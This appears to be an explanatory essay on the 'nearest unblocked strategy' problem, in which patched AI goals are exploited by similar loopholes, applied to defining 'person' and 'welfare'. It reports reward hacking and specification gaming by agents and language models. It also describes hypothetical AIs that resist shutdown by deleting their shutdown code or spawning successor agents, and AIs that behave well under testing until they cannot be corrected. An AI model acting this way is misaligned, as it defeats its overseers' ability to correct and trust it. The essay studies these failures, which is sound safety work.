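# Patching the concepts of person and welfare, and the nearest unblocked strategy problem

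## What is the nearest unblocked strategy problem?

The nearest unblocked strategy problem is a predicted difficulty in controlling artificial agents that search for the best way to reach a goal. When the designers forbid one unwanted method, the agent is likely to choose a very similar one that the prohibition doesn't cover. The problem is most serious for goals that refer to what people value, such as "make people happy" or "harm no person", because nobody has an exact definition of "happy" or "person".

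AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong illustrates the problem with a cleaning robot in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*. The robot rushes through its job and knocks over a white vase, so the designers add a rule against breaking white vases. On its next run, it breaks a blue one. The designers add a rule about blue vases, then further rules about red vases, mauve-turquoise vases, and finally black vases with cloisonné enamel.

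Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described the general problem in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the reference site Arbital. Suppose some criterion ranks X as the best option. The designers dislike X, so they add a penalty P, which they think excludes everything of that kind. The next-best option may then be X′, the one most similar to X that does not trigger P.

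Suppose the robot loses one point for every second a job takes, and it can sweep straight through the white vase in 10 seconds, through the blue vase in 11, or carefully around both in 20. It goes through the white vase. A penalty of 100 points for breaking white vases lowers that route's score to −110 and leaves the other two at −11 and −20, so the robot now goes through the blue vase. The careful route, which the designers wanted, scores highest only when penalties cover every faster one. The robot takes the highest-scoring route still available, which in this example happens to be similar to the banned one. It has no preference for closeness, although Armstrong describes the agent as motivated to stay as close as possible to the banned strategy.

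An *optimizer* is any process that searches a set of options, its *option space*, and selects those that score highest on some criterion. The option space grows as the system becomes more capable. The *intended concept* is what the designers mean by a word, and a *proxy* is the criterion the optimizer uses in its place. In the robot example, the proxy for "clean up without doing damage" is seconds plus a list of colours. A *patch* is a rule, penalty or labelled example that the designers add to exclude an unwanted case they have found. A *boundary case* is an instance that a definition classifies differently from the intended concept, or that the intended concept doesn't settle. If the robot's definition of damage is "a broken white vase", the blue vase is a boundary case.

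One of Armstrong's readers objected that nobody patches so clumsily. A child whose grandfather shouts at him for breaking a white vase does not conclude that he may break other things, and engineers usually know their system well enough to write a fairly general fix. The reply under the post was that the patches were meant to be illustrative, not realistic. The objection is fair for vases, since one rule about vases replaces the whole list of colours, though Armstrong notes that even the rule about white vases takes some learning, because it has to hold in every place and every kind of light. But the objection assumes that the designers can state the general rule once they see that they need it. Taylor (2016) considers the instruction to find a cure for Parkinson's disease without doing anything drastic, and observes that naive attempts to formalize such goals usually turn out to reward behaviour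 that nobody intended.

### Related ideas

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people aim at the measure itself. If a government pays schools by exam results, schools will teach to the exam.

*Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (Armstrong, 2019) argues that an AI's situation differs in one respect from that of a manager rewarded for meeting a proxy. The manager and the employer both know roughly what the employer wants, such as a successful company, but success is hard to measure, so the employer rewards a rise in the share price. An AI's designers have trouble *defining* what they want, and the proxy they write down is the AI's goal, not an external check on its work. Better auditing would therefore help the employer much more than it would help designers who cannot say what the auditors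 should look for.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term *perverse instantiation* for cases where an AI satisfies the stated criteria of its goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who set it. *Edge instantiation*, an article on the wiki of the discussion forum LessWrong, describes a narrower pattern. On many problems, the highest-scoring solution is at an extreme of the possible options, and to a human it looks like a very unnatural instance of the goal or not an instance at all. Bill Hibbard, an early writer on the goals of AI, suggested training AIs to make humans smile, using pictures of smiling people as examples. Yudkowsky answered that a sufficiently powerful system would fill the reachable universe with molecule-sized smiley faces. The system maximizes the number of smiles, and because the goal doesn't specify their size, it makes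 them tiny to fit more.

The search pushes the system towards the smallest smiles. Ambiguity alone would not do this, because a system that chose at random among all the things that count as smiles might make an odd choice, but it would have no tendency to pick the smallest ones. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has made the more general point that an optimizer that maximizes some features of a solution tends to drive the features its goal leaves out to extreme values. For example, a system that maximized only human safety would reduce human freedom to zero.

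Edge instantiation concerns where the best-scoring option lies, and the nearest unblocked strategy problem concerns what happens after the designers remove that option. The same LessWrong article illustrates both with a version of the sorcerer's apprentice. An agent instructed to fill a cauldron floods the workplace, because its score keeps rising with the amount of water. The designers then forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material. It builds other agents without exceeding that limit, and these build still more agents and flood the workplace again. In both rounds the agent could have poured four buckets and stopped, but that plan scored lower than flooding. Building machines is not much like pouring water, so the second plan is "nearest" to the first only in the loose sense that it also produces a flood and therefore a high score.

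Arbital's *Patch resistance* calls a problem patch-resistant if most simple fixes fail to resolve it and regenerate it somewhere else. Such a problem may still be solvable. According to an explanation in the article's revision history on LessWrong, the label is relative to the state of the art, so someone might call the nearest unblocked strategy problem patch-resistant because they believe that a goal system covering everything people value is possible and would remove most of the problem, but that nobody yet knows how to build one.

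Arbital traces most alleged cases to one of two sources. Sometimes the unwanted behaviour helps with almost any goal. For example, an AI that can rewrite itself deletes its shutdown code because it achieves less when it is off. If the designers attach a penalty of a million points to deleting the code, the AI writes a function that restarts it after each shutdown. If they then penalize running after a shutdown, it builds a separate agent to carry on the work while it is technically off. In other cases, the behaviour the designers want has no short description, so every simple substitute gives the wrong behaviour the highest score. "Person" and "welfare" mainly raise this second difficulty, although an AI with a badly defined concept of either could also have reasons to resist correction.

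### Why a concept may be hard to write down

A concept can defeat a definition for quite different reasons, and they have different consequences for anyone trying to patch it.

A concept's boundary may be complex but determinate. Arbital's example is "poisonous". Humans have a single word for it, but the boundary between poisonous and harmless substances is so intricate in molecular terms that no short rule describes it. Whether a given dose of a substance is poisonous to a given species still usually has a definite answer, so further investigation can show whether a patch for such a concept is right or wrong. The difficulty for designers is the number of patches they need.

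Yudkowsky holds that human values are like this on a much larger scale, a thesis known as the *complexity of value*. He compares the likely result of patching them with an episode in the history of AI. Researchers in formal logic wanted a program to infer a burglar from a ringing alarm, and to withdraw the inference on learning that there had been an earthquake. Their logics kept accumulating special cases until causal models captured the whole pattern compactly. Yudkowsky doesn't expect the same for values. On his view, causal reasoning has a common core, whereas what people value varies along many independent dimensions, and getting one right doesn't make the others right. Someone patching a value concept could instead find the history encouraging, since the list of exceptions stopped growing once researchers found the right representation. Whether values have a similar core matters a great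 deal for patching, and the analogy alone can't settle it.

Vagueness is a different problem. Some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting every hair on them would not settle the question. Armstrong distinguishes this sort of "fuzziness" from ordinary uncertainty because it would remain even with complete knowledge of the universe, logic and human brains. A patch for a vague concept therefore has to draw a line that the concept itself does not contain. If a clinic defines baldness as fewer than 10,000 hairs and pays its surgeons for each patient who is no longer bald, it should expect many patients to end up with just over 10,000. The the clinic's threshold was not a factual error, and raising it to 12,000 would only lead surgeons to aim for just over 12,000 instead.

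In 1945, the philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term *open texture* for the possibility that a previously adequate definition will not clearly settle an unforeseen kind of case. "Mother" worked well as long as the woman who bore a child was always the woman whose egg it had grown from. Egg donation separated the two roles, and earlier usage did not settle which one made a woman the mother. Waismann thought that more exact rules could cure vagueness but not open texture, because nobody can list in advance all the kinds of case that might arise. Patches to such a concept therefore come after the cases they address. It is also dangerous to attach an optimizer with a growing option space to such a concept, because the optimizer itself may produce new cases.

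In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an interview on a podcast about AI risk, Armstrong said that when a definition no longer settles new cases, the old concept sometimes has one real successor and sometimes several. His example of several is temperature. The successors to the everyday notion of a hot or cold day include the physical quantity, which physicists now define through the relation between energy and entropy, and how warm something feels to a person, which belongs to the study of the brain. Designers who learn enough about the new case can hope to find the right extension of their concept if it has only one successor. If there are several, learning more may only clarify the options, and someone still has to choose between them.

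### Origin of the name

Yudkowsky first called the problem "Nearest Unblocked Neighbor". Old revisions of the LessWrong article still use that name and describe a programmer who tries to exclude a class of solutions X, only for the agent to find something that is "not technically an X" but shares its undesirable features. Their example is a "neutral genie", which obeys the wording of its goal and neither loves nor hates the person who gave it. Told to produce human happiness, the genie plans to use heroin, an example that the later article develops at length. The genie is neutral to show that an agent needs no hidden liking for the forbidden solution to choose a similar one, because it does so whenever its top-ranked solution is blocked.

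The idea was in circulation by early 2016, since the LessWrong article on edge instantiation, last edited on 12 March of that year, uses both the old name and the new one. Armstrong's post about the vases, dated 23 February 2017 in LessWrong's index of posts, uses only the new name. In 2019 he called the same problem the "closest unblocked strategy".

### What would count as success

In the vase example, the shop contains a limited number of things to break, so a patient owner might eventually add a patch for each one. Whether finitely many patches can also make a concept like "person" or "welfare" safe to optimize depends on what "safe" means.

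In Yudkowsky's notation, the proxy in round *i* of patching is Uᵢ, and its best attainable option Xᵢ turns out to be bad. The designers add a penalty Pᵢ, which gives a new proxy Uᵢ₊₁, and the system settles on something acceptable until its option space next expands. If the designers stop after *n* patches, they might claim that no remaining option is bad under the intended concept. This is the most demanding standard, and it requires the patched definition to correctly classify even options that the optimizer would never choose.

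A weaker claim is that *no bad option is selected*. Bad options may still exist, as long as an acceptable one outscores them. If the shop widens its aisles so that the careful route takes 9 seconds, the robot leaves the vases alone without any rule about vases. But this safety depends on which options are available. If a faster route opened through the porcelain cabinet, the robot would take it, even though the rules hadn't changed. Arbital's warning about patch resistance concerns this kind of failure: whatever designers had to patch until it worked at one level of capability will probably break at a much higher one.

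Both claims describe the system only after the last patch. The designers also need to assume that *no catastrophe occurs before the last patch*. A list that would have been perfect after a hundred corrections is useless if the ninetieth mistake is irreversible. Yudkowsky grants that a long run of patches might end well if the system kept checking new plans with its users, did not deceive them, let them edit its goals, and did nothing disastrous before they had done so, but he advises against relying on this. In the shop example, the designers add each new rule after the system breaks a vase. When the concept is "person", they may discover that they defined it too narrowly only after the system has acted on that definition.

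## Why does blocking one strategy lead to another like it?

The longest worked example of the problem is Arbital's story of an AI whose goal is human happiness. Its utility function, the rule that scores each outcome, measures happiness in human brains. The story generously assumes that the programmers can see the AI's plans before it acts and, until near the end, can edit its goal whenever they like.

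At first the AI has few options, and the best ways it knows of making people happy are harmless. It organizes files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. This encourages the programmers to give it more computing power, which gives it new options.

1. The AI plans to give people heroin. The programmers add a penalty of 100 points for any event in which it administers heroin.
2. It plans to give them cocaine instead. The programmers read through the schedule of prohibited drugs and add a penalty for each one.
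3. It considers research into a new happiness drug that is not on the list. After some work, the programmers define a category that covers the AI forcibly giving anyone any psychoactive drug.
4. It plans to build an external machine that administers heroin, because the category covers only what the AI does itself. The programmers extend the penalty to machines in general.
5. It plans to pay humans to administer the heroin. The programmers extend the penalty to all involuntary use of drugs that produce happiness, whoever gives them.
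6. It plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. The programmers add a penalty of 100 points for persuading people to use drugs.
7. It goes back to helping landladies, and it becomes so capable that nobody can edit it against its will. Then it finds a further option, which is to alter human brains so that they produce extremely high levels of their own opiates, and to look after the twitching bodies. Nobody takes a drug, so none of the penalties applies.

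The programmers learn from their mistakes. Their first patch covers one substance, and their fifth covers every substance and everyone who might supply it. But each patch still relies on an assumption about which drug it is, who gives it or whether the recipient agrees, and the next plan violates that assumption. All six patches apply only to plans that involve a drug.

The fifth patch is also too broad. A rule broad enough to cover hired humans also covers psychiatrists, so the programmers have to adjust it to stop the AI from trying to close the better parts of psychiatric hospitals. That adds an exception for hospitals, which the AI might exploit in a later plan.

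### How the optimum moves

In Yudkowsky's notation, Uᵢ is the utility function in round *i*, Xᵢ is its optimum and Pᵢ is the penalty the programmers add, so Uᵢ₊₁ = Uᵢ + Pᵢ. Suppose Pᵢ is −100 for every option it covers and 0 for the rest.

The table follows a shortened version of the story, using invented numbers. Each row except the last gives the proxy scores at one stage, and the last row gives each option's value under the intended concept. A dash marks an option the AI can't yet conceive of.

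| Stage | Chores | Heroin | Cocaine | Altered brains | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U₁, few options | 10 | – | – | – | Chores |
| U₁, heroin becomes available | 10 | 90 | – | – | Heroin |
| U₂, after a penalty on heroin | 10 | −10 | – | – | Chores |
| U₂, cocaine becomes available | 10 | −10 | 85 | – | Cocaine |
| U₃, after a penalty on all other drugs | 10 | −10 | −15 | – | Chores |
| U₃, altered brains become available | 10 | −10 | −15 | 95 | Altered brains |
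| *Intended value* | 10 | −80 | −80 | −100 | |

After each patch, the AI does chores, with an intended value of 10, exactly as it did at the start. The patches lower the scores of two options but don't change the rule that gave them high scores, so that rule also gives a high score to the next option of the same kind.

### Why the replacement is usually similar

Heroin scores 90 because of its effect on the brain. Cocaine works by a different chemical route but also produces intense pleasure, so it scores nearly as much. The first patch tests for the identity of the drug, which contributes nothing to the score. An option keeps its high score if it has the features the proxy rewards and lacks those the patch tests for. It will often resemble the banned option because it shares whatever made that option attractive. Arbital points out that people who obey only the letter of the law respond to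 a ban in much the same way, by switching to something similar that the ban doesn't cover.

Suppose an optimizer chooses the dose of a drug, and the proxy score of a dose *x* is 100 − (x − 8)². The best dose is 8, which scores 100. If the designers ban every dose between 7 and 9, the best remaining doses are 7 and 9, which each score 99. Doses further from 8 score less, so the optimizer moves just far enough to leave the banned range.

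If there is also an option unrelated to doses that scores 95, it still loses to a dose of 7 after the narrow ban. But if the designers ban everything between 5 and 11, the best remaining doses score only 91, and the optimizer switches to the unrelated option. In both cases the optimizer takes the highest-scoring option left, and after a wider ban that option can be quite different from the old strategy. Designers who write broad patches may therefore find the replacements harder to foresee, since looking near the old strategy no longer helps. In Arbital's story, banning one drug leads to another drug, and banning every kind of drug-giving leads to brain surgery or something like it.

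*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes a simulation in which language models looked for loopholes in rules, on subjects such as pharmaceutical patents and credit cards, while the system patched the loopholes they found. The models kept finding new ones over 100 iterations. Many patches changed the visible wording of the reward but left the mechanism of the exploit in place, and later outputs often used the same mechanism in a form that looked more compliant. The patches may still have done some good, because in most environments the models found their highest-scoring loopholes early.

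### Penalties that are too small

A penalty can also fail to deter an option that it covers. In the table, heroin scores 80 more than chores, so a penalty of 100 is enough to deter it. If the AI discovers a longer-lasting form of heroin that scores 150, that option still scores 50 after the penalty, which is 40 more than chores. In general, a fixed penalty *p* deters an option only if the option's advantage over the best unpenalized alternative is less than *p*. When the advantage is larger, the AI needs no loophole and accepts the penalty, as a company may accept a fine for a profitable offence.

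Researchers on self-driving cars have made this mistake with collisions. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined published reward functions, the formulas that score a car's behaviour during training. For nine of these formulas, they could compare a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the trip with the crash the higher score.

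The other two formulas failed a test that allowed for chance. Suppose that staying parked scores 0, a successful trip 50 and a crash −100. A car that crashes on one trip in four averages 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points, so it should drive. It does better to stay parked only if it crashes on more than a third of its trips. Knox and colleagues calculated the corresponding threshold for each published formula and compared it with accident rates in the United States. Even the most cautious of the nine would have approved a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as a drunk driver aged 16 or 17, by their rough estimate. (One of the nine was for a racing video game, where the comparison is unfair.)

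The obvious remedy is a larger penalty, but if the collision penalty is severe, a car that still drives badly may learn never to move. According to Knox and colleagues, the penalty weight that discourages crashes without stopping the car depends on how well the car drives, and would generally have to rise as it improves. They suggest choosing the correct final weight first and phasing it in during training. This is reasonable advice for collisions, because people can recognize a crash and say roughly how many they will tolerate.

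An infinite penalty would deter every option it covered. But an agent that weighs outcomes by their probability would then avoid any action with even a slight chance of leading to heroin use, and nearly every action has one. The penalty also wouldn't deter cocaine use, because it covers only heroin.

Penalties work much better when a program can detect every violation. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a test environment for language models that write code, a model can cheat only by editing a file, which an automatic file comparison detects. Larger penalties during training also reduced cheating on two other sets of coding problems, from 38% to 15% on one and from 14% to 3% on the other. No such comparison could show whether a plan makes people happy in the sense the programmers meant.

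### Why rare cases matter

Strange options like altered brains would be too rare to matter if a system picked its options at random. Suppose one option in a million is a boundary case that scores higher on the proxy than any ordinary option. A random draw would pick such a case with a probability of 0.000001.

If one option in a million is a boundary case, a tester who looks at 1,000 random options has only about one chance in a thousand of seeing one. An optimizer that makes ten million independent draws and keeps the best will select a boundary case if its sample contains even one. The probability that it does is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000, or about 0.99995.

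*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a formula of the same form for chatbots. If the *i*th query has a probability pᵢ of producing a harmful answer, the probability of at least one harmful answer among *n* queries is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). A behaviour that never occurs in a small trial may therefore appear once the public sends the chatbot billions of queries. The chatbot gives an answer on every draw, however, so nearly all its answers are still harmless. An optimizer acts only on the draw it ranks highest, even if that draw is the one bad option among ten million.

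The calculation assumes that the draws are independent and that the boundary cases score highest. Real optimizers' draws usually aren't independent, because they build on options that have already scored well. They may therefore reach a boundary case in far fewer than ten million trials, or miss one that is unlike the options near it. The second assumption matters more, because if boundary cases had ordinary scores, the search would be no more likely to select them than any other option. Edge instantiation is a reason to expect that some will score very highly.

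### The conditions under which it happens

Arbital gives three preconditions for the problem.

The first is that the system *searches*, so that when something blocks X it moves on to another option that meets the same criterion. An agent that chooses actions for their consequences does this, but a vending machine whose owner removes the button for crisps won't find another way to supply them. The search can be a poor one. In an example from Arbital, an early chess program keeps throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board because of some flaw in its reasoning. If its programmers forbid that move, it may well throw the queen onto the left edge because of the same flaw. Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who commented on the article, disagree about whether advanced AI systems will search for the maximum of an explicit goal.

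The second precondition is a *rich domain*, for which the Alignment Forum's reference entry *Rich domain* gives two criteria. The search space must be too large and irregular for humans to find all the best strategies, and humans must not know enough about how the domain works to rule out particular events or outcomes with certainty.

Tic-tac-toe, which Arbital uses as a contrast, meets neither criterion. If an agent's designers forbid it to play in the centre, no other square is equivalent, because the centre lies on four winning lines, each corner on three, and each remaining square on two. If they forbid the top left corner instead, the agent can substitute any of the other three corners, which are equivalent at the start of the game. The problem therefore exists even in tic-tac-toe, but the designers can inspect all nine squares, notice the symmetry and ban all four corners. In a rich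 domain, they can't be confident that they have listed every substitute, even if some finite list would in principle be enough.

This applies only to tic-tac-toe as a mathematical structure. In *Logical game*, Yudkowsky distinguishes "logical" chess, in which the universe contains only the board and two players, from chess in the real world, where a player can bribe, drug or shoot the opponent. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* adds bribing the referees, sabotaging the cameras to make the opponent appear to have cheated, and switching the pieces while the opponent isn't looking. A rule against one of these methods leaves the others available, and some of them have little in common except that they win the game.

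Software agents may already treat chess as more than moves on the board. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) cites a Palisade Research report that reasoning models, including o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, showed behaviour resembling specification gaming when set to play chess. An agent that plays through a computer may be able to act on the computer as well as the board, and the rules of chess don't limit what it does to the computer.

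The third precondition is that the designers have *no exact specification of value* for the domain. Logical chess is too complicated for a human to identify the winning moves reliably, but a programmer can define checkmate exactly. A program that searches for checkmate may find moves that look bizarre to its programmers, but they have no reason to forbid them, because the moves still win. Programmers can't define happiness as exactly, so when the AI proposes something bizarre, they have to judge for themselves whether it is a brilliant way of making people happy or a failure of their definition.

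In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), an agent in a small artificial world was trained only on a cheap sensor's reports. It found two separate ways to exploit the gap between those reports and what it had accomplished. Because the experimenters had built the world themselves, they could derive an exact equation linking the reported reward, the true reward and a measure of cost. With a hard limit on the cost, the equation guarantees a minimum level of true performance. The agent exploited a bad proxy as readily as any other would, but its designers could prove that their fix worked because they could write down the true objective.

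Even when all three preconditions hold, a flawed proxy may do no harm. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) deliberately wrote nine faulty proxies for simulated tasks and trained increasingly capable agents on them. Five led to worse results by the true standard and four did not. In one of the harmless cases, a proxy for an aeroplane video game rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. More capable agents survived longer and so passed more checkpoints, which also raised their true score. Some agents, though, exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level.

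### Why a patched system can look safe

In the table, the AI goes wrong only when a new option becomes available, and its goal doesn't change at those moments. Arbital's *Context disaster* calls this pattern "more possibilities, more problems". Let V be the value of an outcome to humans, with 0 as the value of never running the AI. Widening the option space from Π₁ to Π₂ can change the best option under U from one with positive V to one with negative V. In the last two stages of the table, U₃ stays the same while the intended value of its optimum falls from 10 to −100.

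Pan and colleagues observed such reversals in their simulations. They defined an agent's optimization power as the set of policies it can effectively search, and enlarged this set partly by using bigger neural networks. In one task, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway from a slip road. The designers wanted short journeys, but the proxy was average speed. Agents with small networks let the car merge, which briefly slowed the traffic, while those with large networks stopped it on the slip road for good. Average speed rose because the many cars on the motorway no longer had to brake, but the average journey became longer because the stopped car never arrived.

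In four of the nine cases, the agents' behaviour changed sharply at some level of capability, with little warning in the results for weaker agents. Pan and colleagues also varied how finely an agent could adjust a car's acceleration, which is close to adding options directly. Finer control lowered the true score but left the proxy score roughly unchanged. They did not patch the proxies between rounds, so their results concern only the effect of a wider search under a fixed goal.

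Recent language models show a similar trend, though the evidence is less controlled. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) compares models on tasks that all of them appeared to pass. On 49 such tasks from the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, the share passed at least once by reward hacking rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for the later Claude Fable 5. The comparison did not equalize the models' access to the internet or to the code's history, and the rates depend on how many opportunities for cheating each task offered, so they don't measure a tendency inherent in the models.

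Arbital explains the limits of testing with two barrels. Drawing balls at random from one barrel supports predictions about the next ball from that barrel. Statistics alone guarantees nothing about a different barrel, although any similarity between the two is some evidence. Testing an AI before its option space grows has the same limit, because the AI will then be choosing from a different barrel. Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure, but both sets of queries came from the same distribution. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) likewise splits one collection of queries into a test set and a deployment set.

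Patching makes the test results even less informative. If the patches in the table have captured what the programmers mean by happiness, the AI will do chores. If the patches cover only the drugs that the programmers had thought of, the AI will still do chores until some other option becomes available. Observing this good behaviour therefore gives almost no reason to prefer one hypothesis to the other. The programmers were also bound to observe it eventually, because they kept adding penalties until they did.

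Designers commonly tune reward functions by trial and error. All eight research groups that described their methods to Knox and colleagues did this, adjusting the function until the car drove satisfactorily. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers then usually train the final system for longer than the trial versions. If so, the final training searches for high-reward strategies more thoroughly than the trials used to tune the reward function did.

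An AI might also deliberately behave well in tests. In another version of Arbital's story, the AI remembers that the programmers changed its goal after it tickled people to make them smile. It predicts that they would do the same if it gave anyone heroin, so it waits until they can no longer stop it. Bostrom calls this a *treacherous turn*. Tools that expose an AI's reasoning might catch the first sign of such a plan, but they would find no hidden plan to alter anyone's brain in the patched AI of the table, because it has not yet thought of doing so. Its programmers could describe unfamiliar options to it and see how its goal scores them, but they would have to think of those options first. LessWrong's article on edge instantiation calls this kind of check exceptionally untrustworthy, since an advanced agent searches a larger space of solutions than its designers can.

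## What happens when the concept being patched is "person"?

A definition of "person" can exclude someone who is a person or include something that is not. An optimizer's goal determines which mistake it can exploit. An optimizer with the rule "harm no person" gains from a wrong exclusion because it can use or destroy the excluded being without a penalty. An optimizer with the goal "benefit as many persons as possible" gains from a wrong inclusion if the included beings take few resources to produce.

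A patch that stops an AI from overlooking persons can make it more likely to count things that aren't persons. Suppose the designers worry about conscious software, so they count every program that might be conscious as a person. Their AI is then less likely to harm conscious programs. But if it also has the goal of benefiting persons, it can pursue that goal by filling a data centre with programs that are probably not conscious. The designers could avoid this conflict by using a broad definition for the prohibition and a narrow one for the goal, but they would then have to write two definitions.

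### Persons inside a model

An AI might harm persons who exist only inside its own computations. Arbital's *Mindcrime* explains how this could happen by comparing models of people with models of aeroplanes. A rough model of an aeroplane may contain only its shape, its mass and the power of its engines, but a model good enough for engineers has to simulate the flow of air over the wings. As the predictions improve, the computation looks more like a simulated flight. Similarly, an AI predicting how a man called Fred will behave will do better with a model that reproduces more of his thinking. At some level of detail the running model may be conscious, and it would then be a person, even if it were neither Fred nor human.

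The AI might run millions of these models to see which fits Fred best. Some would model an unhappy Fred, and the AI would stop running each model when new evidence counted against it. If the models are persons, the AI has made some of them suffer and killed nearly all of them. Bostrom uses the term *mindcrime* for moral harm that an AI does through its own computations.

In *Nonperson Predicates* (December 2008), Yudkowsky imagines a very accurate model of himself that would say it was conscious if asked, for much the same reason that he does. This is a good reason to worry only if consciousness depends on what a system computes rather than what it is made of. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, accept that assumption and conclude that a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain would be conscious. Someone who thinks consciousness requires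 living tissue will reject the assumption and see nothing wrong with deleting a model of Fred.

An efficient AI might store a probability distribution over Fred's possible moods instead of simulating an exact Fred in each mood. Arbital accepts this but argues that the rest of the model might still contain enough detail to be conscious. Greater efficiency should therefore reduce the number of persons an AI creates by accident, but nobody knows whether that number would fall to zero.

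An AI could also create conscious programs without modelling humans. It might run conscious models of its successors when it considers redesigning itself, and the most efficient program for an internal task, such as allocating memory, might be a conscious agent.

Suppose that Fred's AI has the rule "harm no person", and that its designers define a person as a living human being.

1. The AI runs unhappy models of Fred and deletes them, as in Arbital's example. The designers extend the definition to simulations of individual humans.
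2. As an illustration of what might follow, the AI models a composite of several thousand people like Fred, which is not a simulation of any individual. The designers add every program that would call itself conscious if someone asked.
3. In a further illustrative step, the AI removes the part of the model that answers questions, because it only needs to predict what Fred will buy. The designers add every program that is visibly organized like a human mind.
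4. The AI runs an ordinary conscious program in a scrambled form that the definition fails to recognize. Yudkowsky raises this possibility in the discussion under Arbital's article. The designers stop listing persons and instead permit only a few kinds of program that seem harmless, such as models of gravity.
5. The AI finds a permitted model of gravity that encodes a human, which is another of Arbital's examples.

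A model predicts Fred well because it resembles his thinking, and that resemblance is also what might make it a person. So when a rule blocks some of the best models, the best ones left are unusually likely to be persons too, even though the AI gains nothing from the suffering itself. The sequence also assumes that the designers notice the problem every time. They might not, because while the owner of the vase shop can hear a vase break, an AI could delete a million models of Fred without any change in its outward behaviour.

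### A test that only rules persons out

Yudkowsky's proposed solution is a *nonperson predicate*, a test that takes a program and returns either 0 for "not a person" or 1 for "don't know". The test must return 1 for every person but may return either value for anything else, so it does not require a full definition of a person. A 0 proves that the program is not a person, and the AI may run only programs that receive a 0. If the test returns 1 for a harmless program, the AI only has to find another program. Designers can also use several tests together, since a 0 from any one of them is enough.

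To write such a test, the designers need to know only one property that every person must have, so that the test can pass any program that lacks it. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) proposes three necessary conditions: agency, self-awareness, and *theory of mind*, which is the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others. If Ward is right, a program without a theory of mind is not a person. But newborn babies presumably lack one too, and few people would want an AI to create and delete programs that suffer as babies do. An Arbital reader complained that the article uses "sapient", "sentient" and "person" interchangeably. "Sentient" covers at least all mammals, whereas "sapient" might cover any sufficiently intelligent AI. The designers have to choose which of these properties deserves protection before they can say whether a test is valid.

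A test can also be valid but useless. Arbital's *Nonperson predicate* gives the example "Rocks are okay, everything else might be a person", which never passes a person but also prevents the AI from running any software. A useful test has to pass enough programs for the AI to do its job, including reasonably good models of people. Arbital gives three reasons why this may be very hard.

Philosophers disagree about which programs are conscious more than they disagree about most philosophical questions. A nonperson predicate needs only a partial answer, but its designers have to be sure of that part. Yudkowsky thinks that half an understanding of consciousness would be enough in theory, but he suspects that in practice nobody can resolve only half of their confusion about it.

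Another obstacle is that some harmless-looking classes of program are *Turing-complete*, which means that their members can together carry out any computation. If a program can be a person, then some member of every such class is a person. For example, a large enough system of orbiting bodies could work as a computer that runs a human mind. Designers therefore can't approve models of gravity as a class, but they could approve small ones. A model of the sun and eight planets needs only 54 numbers, three for the position and three for the velocity of each body, which at ordinary precision is surely too little to hold a mind.

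A size limit is thus a nonperson predicate that passes more than rocks. Whether it would pass a useful model of Fred depends on how small a mind can be. According to Bostrom and Shulman, many theories of consciousness, taken literally, imply that extremely simple systems could be conscious to some degree. They think those theories or the literal readings may be wrong, and that any significant degree of consciousness requires a lot of computation.

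Arbital's remaining reason is the nearest unblocked strategy problem. Even a very rare mistake in the test could matter, because the AI searches the approved programs for the one that best predicts Fred, and a program that is a person may well predict him better than any of the others.

Another of Arbital's readers pointed out that the test must not create a person to check for one. If the test runs a program and asks it whether it is conscious, any harm has happened by the time it answers. Less direct methods might also create a person. When a test S examines a program π, the examination is itself a computation, S(π). Before running S(π), the designers need to know that it contains no person. If they use S to find out, they have to run S on S(π), but they would first need to check that computation too, and so on without end. A size limit avoids this regress because counting the numbers in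 a program is too simple a task to create anyone, but a test that has to understand how a program works may not avoid it.

Under the 2008 post, the economist Robin Hanson asked why the designers couldn't leave the whole question to the AI. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would have to understand consciousness without ever simulating anything conscious. In the discussion on Arbital, a commenter whom he addresses as Paul suggested a more modest version, in which a system learns to predict Yudkowsky's own answers to questions like "Might this computation be mindcrime?" The system would have to approve most useful computations and flag all the dangerous ones, but it could avoid marginal cases or ask about them. Yudkowsky thought this was nearly as hard as building a fully trustworthy AI, and feared that a brute-force attempt might simulate trillions of versions of him.

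They disagree about how much a system can learn about human judgment without modelling humans in detail. Language models provide some evidence for Paul's side. Ward cites studies in which they outperform humans on some tests of theory of mind, and nobody built them by simulating a brain. But this evidence counts only if language models are not themselves persons, and Ward finds the research on that question surprisingly inconclusive.

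### Avoiding detailed models of people

Arbital also considers an AI that does not model minds at all, or uses only a few simple models of minds that its designers are confident are not sentient. An AI that designs batteries, for example, has little need to model a particular person. Although the designers can't measure personhood, they can limit the memory and computing time the AI spends predicting any one human.

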